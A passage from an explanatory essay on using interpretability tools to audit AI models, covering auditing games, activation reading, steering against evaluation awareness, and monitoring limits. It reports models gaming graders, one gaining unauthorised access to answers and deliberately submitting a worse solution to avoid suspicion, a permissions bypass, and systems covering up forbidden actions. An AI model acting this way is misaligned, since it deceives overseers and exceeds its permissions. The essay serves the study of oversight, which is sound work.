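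Karvonen and colleagues explain why the same kinds of tools can work in auditing games and fail on CHIVE's claims. Narrow training on a planted trait leaves traces in the activations that are unrelated to the current prompt. If a model is hiding a secret word, for example, an investigator can look for concepts that are active but appear nowhere in the conversation. In ordinary behaviour like the randomNum error, the cause is already in the prompt, so no such concept stands out. This explanation is plausible, though Sheshadri and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders helped little on average even with planted traits. Success in an auditing game may therefore be weak evidence that a tool will work on a trait that developed gradually during ordinary training.

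### What a model thinks about its grader

Some models write openly about their graders. Højmark and colleagues report that early training snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and adjusted their answers to match. A Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

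Written reasoning doesn't reveal every case where a model may be relying on the grader. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of runs, but acted as the grader would want in 39 to 42 per cent. So in at least 7 per cent of runs, they acted as the grader would want without writing about it. Some of those actions may have had another cause, but we can't tell which from the transcripts alone.

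Anthropic therefore also looks for such thoughts in its models' activations and has published results in system cards, the reports it releases with new models. For the Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5 cards, it used tools for reading activations to check, for example, whether a model silently recognised a test or was reasoning about its grader. According to Karvonen and colleagues, most of these examples come with warnings about how far to trust the tools.

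In a separate summary of their work, Karvonen and colleagues discuss a typical finding, that a model "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". This is reassuring only if the model would have respected the permissions if it had thought the bypass was illegitimate, and the activations don't establish that. Researchers often take such readings after the model has acted, when a representation of deception could reflect what the model did rather than the intention that led to it. Most case studies also don't compare the readings with what somebody could conclude from the transcript alone. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive.

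Changing the activations is a stronger test. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe how Anthropic steered Sonnet 4.5 to suppress its awareness of being evaluated. If a model behaves worse once it no longer represents the situation as a test, that representation was probably contributing to its good behaviour. Any large disturbance might make a model behave worse, so researchers also need to steer just as strongly in an unrelated direction as a control.

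In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team said it had moved away from its long-standing aim of fully explaining how neural networks work and towards research that could improve safety within 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason was the difficulty of monitoring models from outside. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so its transcripts reveal less. Claude and other AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so. Nanda and colleagues describe a similar change that Google DeepMind's team made a year earlier.

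Lindsey adds that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is more tractable, though not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. CHIVE's results don't contradict this choice, because a monitor only has to detect that a model is thinking about concealment, which is easier than predicting whether an edit to the prompt would have stopped it.

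### Which evidence for which question

If a tester can make a clean edit to the input and run the policy again, the result shows directly whether the policy relies on the edited signal. Reading the activations can at best predict that result. CHIVE suggests that such predictions are not yet useful, and the attention shares in π0.5 would have misled anyone who used them instead of the test with random sentences.

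Internal evidence is more useful when the tester doesn't know what to edit or has no clean way to edit it. Changing one word of the prompt cannot remove a model's suspicion that it is being tested, but a researcher can try to reduce that suspicion by steering the model's activations. The theorem on hidden triggers showed that queries alone cannot find certain planted behaviours, though even full access does not always help. In a 2025 auditing game that Sheshadri and colleagues cite, investigators without internal access could not identify deliberately underperforming models.

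Some questions concern both the input and the mechanism and have needed both kinds of test, as with the CoinRun agent's handling of buzzsaws and Claude 3.5 Haiku's wrong answers. In both cases, the researchers first examined the activations to decide what to change, then checked their interpretation against the model's behavior.
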